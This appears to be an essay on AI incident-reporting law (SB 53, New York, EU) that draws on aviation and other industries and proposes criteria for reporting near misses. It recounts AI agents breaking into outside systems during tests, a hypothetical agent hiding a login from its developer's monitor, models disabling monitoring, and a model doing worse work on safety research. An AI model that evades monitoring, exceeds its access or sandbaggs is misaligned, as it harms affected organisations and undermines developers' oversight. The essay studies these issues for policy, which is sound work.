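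Suppose the agent had also disguised the login so that the developer's monitor would ignore it. That would be deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but the developer would still have to decide whether it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. As in the Mythos 5 case, the answer would depend on assumptions that nobody can check, so a company that preferred not to report could choose assumptions that excused it from reporting.

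New York's law would lead to the same results, with a shorter deadline for anything reportable. But the act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could probably require reports of events like this one without passing another law.

In the EU, the developer would have to report the agent's login within five days if it counted as a "serious cybersecurity breach". Since the agent didn't take or break anything, the developer would probably call it a near miss and keep a record in case something worse happened later.

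The Hugging Face attack was a much more serious test of the California law. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for Mission Local that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". But the Institute for Law & AI considered the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois, and found it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable.

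The wording can support both views. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that the incident was reportable because models that broke out of a sealed environment had subverted their developer's controls. Another could reply that exploiting a software flaw does not deceive anyone. A reporting rule should not depend on an argument like this, because the company must decide within days and has an interest in the answer.

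### Who learns from the reports

California lets developers submit their reports confidentially online, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the state does not have to produce its first yearly summary until 2027. The public therefore has no right to see how many reports developers filed in 2026 or what was in them.

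Other companies would learn little from even a prompt summary if it contained only anonymized totals. A count of three incidents would not have led Anthropic to check whether its test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had voluntarily published an account of the Hugging Face attack. This is the best evidence so far that AI companies can learn from each other's near misses.

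SB 53 lets officials pass individual reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's act lets its office share them with other parts of government. Neither law provides for sending them to other AI developers, who could use them to look for the same fault.

Both laws have other ways to collect early warnings. They require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. A company could describe a worrying near miss in the summary. But it would be summarising its own judgement of the risk, and Anthropic later withdrew its first judgement of its break-ins.

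*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. It also says California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked for a stronger law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

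### What news coverage leaves out

Several private groups already record AI incidents in public databases. Kris Shrishak (2023), a technology researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, points out that these databases rely on media reports. Journalists mostly hear about an incident after it has hurt someone.

Near misses are especially likely to stay out of the news. Some of the organizations that Anthropic's models affected noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so they could not have told a reporter before then. When a newspaper does cover an incident, it rarely has the model's instructions or the full record of its actions, which investigators would need to find the cause.

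Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that AI incident databases lack industry support. Most of the top contributors to one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society. By contrast, a US database of dam failures and faults draws on federal programmes, professional organizations and the engineers who work on dams. The AI databases still help show what kinds of harm occur, but a rise in their totals could mean more incidents, more AI use or more journalists covering AI.

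### Copying aviation

Shrishak proposed that developers and users of AI systems should report near misses through a voluntary, confidential system that does not punish them, modelled on aviation's. Wei and Heim examined whether such a model would work by comparing reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine, pesticides and railways. They described each system by seven features. Applying these to NASA's confidential aviation system and SB 53 shows how different the two are:

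| Feature | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Mainly informing the government |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, controllers and mechanics to NASA | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
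| Anonymity | NASA removes names | Confidential reports, anonymized summary |
| What happens next | NASA publishes accounts | Officials may pass on reports and must summarise them |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. The law would then require people to report serious harm, while they could report near misses voluntarily to a body that cannot punish them.

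Wei and Heim argue that near misses are worth collecting because there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a reporting law limited to major harm would miss more than 99% of them. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce accidents, but as the Norwegian signals showed, this depends on whether the near misses and accidents share causes.

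Voluntary reporting has worked less well outside aviation. American railways copied NASA's system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. In medicine, by one estimate, about 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database come from manufacturers that the law requires to file them.

### Who would report, and what protection would they need?

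Unions help to run some of aviation's reporting schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Their engineers could still report unusual behaviour, but many of the people who see AI near misses work outside the company that built the system. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. Outside testers and customers such as the haulage company may also be the first to notice a problem.

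Pesticides may therefore be a better model than airlines for deciding who should report. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and most state governments all contribute reports on pesticides, because the harm can appear anywhere between the field and the dinner table. The disadvantage is that somebody has to bring all the reports together. American cybersecurity has at least 45 federal reporting requirements spread over 22 agencies, and Wei and Heim warn that this makes it harder to combine the data and learn from it. AI reporting could become similarly fragmented as more states write their own laws. California and New York both allow their officials to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least as strict.

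Companies also need to know what will happen to them if they report. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed its role, though it may not have had much choice, since Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion. But a company whose model breaks into a system without the owner noticing could see that lawsuit and decide not to report the break-in.

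Neither state law does much to reassure companies that report. The reporting section of SB 53 does not bar officials from using a report against the company that filed it. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties also apply to large developers that fail to report, so companies have a reason to report events that clearly meet the definition, but no reason to volunteer anything else.

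Legal protection would probably bring in more reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a court case, though survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior. Fear of having records used in court can also lead firms to keep fewer of them, which would be particularly damaging in AI because experiments like Anthropic's replays depend on complete records.

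Aviation's form of protection does not fit AI neatly. The airlines' schemes reject reports of crimes, and breaking into a computer is normally a crime when a person does it. An AI scheme with the same exclusion might reject the most informative cases. One solution would be to bar officials from using the report itself as evidence but still let victims sue over any damage they can prove in other ways. A company would then be no worse off for reporting.

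### Would rivals share?

Wei and Heim think AI companies might hold back information because they compete over how capable and trustworthy their models are. They note that developers have been reluctant to reveal details of their models and training data, some of which an investigator might need.

Removing names from reports would also be less effective than it is in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models. Anyone who read an account of a model publishing a malicious Python package during a test could probably guess the developer. A shared fault may be a security weakness that criminals could use, so companies would sometimes have to fix it before telling others.

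In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged break-ins by their models, which gives some reason to hope that companies will report incidents. But the other three did so after OpenAI had made the problem public, and admitting a fault is easier when competitors have it too. The first company to report a new kind of failure takes a larger risk. Compulsory reporting would reduce that risk because it would no longer set a company apart from its rivals.

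Aviation also has flight recorders, which leave pilots little to gain from hiding an incident. AI companies keep even more detailed records, but outsiders can see them only with the company's permission. OpenAI gave investigators access after the Hugging Face attack, but according to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. The NTSB would have missed its main finding about the Washington collision if it had accepted that condition, because the FAA's worst failure was ignoring a warning. A voluntary AI scheme would need somebody to check a sample of the companies' records for unreported events.

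### Defining a near miss without an agreed path to catastrophe

The EU's definition of a near miss requires someone to judge what could have happened. Nuclear analysts can do this because they know how a reactor melts down. For AI, two competent engineers could disagree about whether the haulage company's login had anything to do with a catastrophe.

Wei and Heim describe several other ways to define an incident, including lists of specific events and thresholds based on what a system did or which procedure it broke. These suit AI better because a company can apply them without a theory of how a global catastrophe might happen. It can tell from its records whether a model used a password that nobody gave it, entered a system outside its task, switched off a monitor or carried on after an instruction to stop.

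Such a list would have to be precise. Some American states used to exempt companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption keys. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Car manufacturers also exploited vague rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. An AI developer could exploit an exception for tests in the same way, so a reporting rule should cover any test in which a model reaches a real outside system, whatever the test was designed to measure.

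No list of criteria will cover every incident worth reporting. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research would not have met any of the four criteria above, because the model broke no access rule and damaged nothing. Engineers could report such findings through a voluntary channel for anything that seems strange, and the agency could add a criterion when the same kind of finding kept appearing.

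### Keeping the numbers manageable

A broad definition could easily produce more reports than anyone can read. Suppose a developer's models do ten million jobs a day and exceed their permissions in one of every 100,000. That would be 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year, from a single company. Most would be harmless, like a Norwegian train passing a faulty signal, and the important ones would be hard to find, as the helicopter encounters were in the Washington controllers' reports.

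A narrow definition would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic searched its records and found only four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. An agency could investigate each of those in depth. It could therefore require a full report whenever a model enters an outside organization's system without permission or disables its developer's monitoring, and ask only for counts of lesser events.

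The agency should also read a random sample of the lesser events, because the companies' filters will reflect what they already think is dangerous. If it read 300 a year and found nothing important, it could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than 1% of the events were important. Among 36,500 events, that could still be as many as 365. The sample would probably reveal a common problem that the companies had wrongly classed as trivial, but miss a rare one. To learn about rare problems, the agency would still depend on an engineer or a customer who noticed something odd and was willing to report it.
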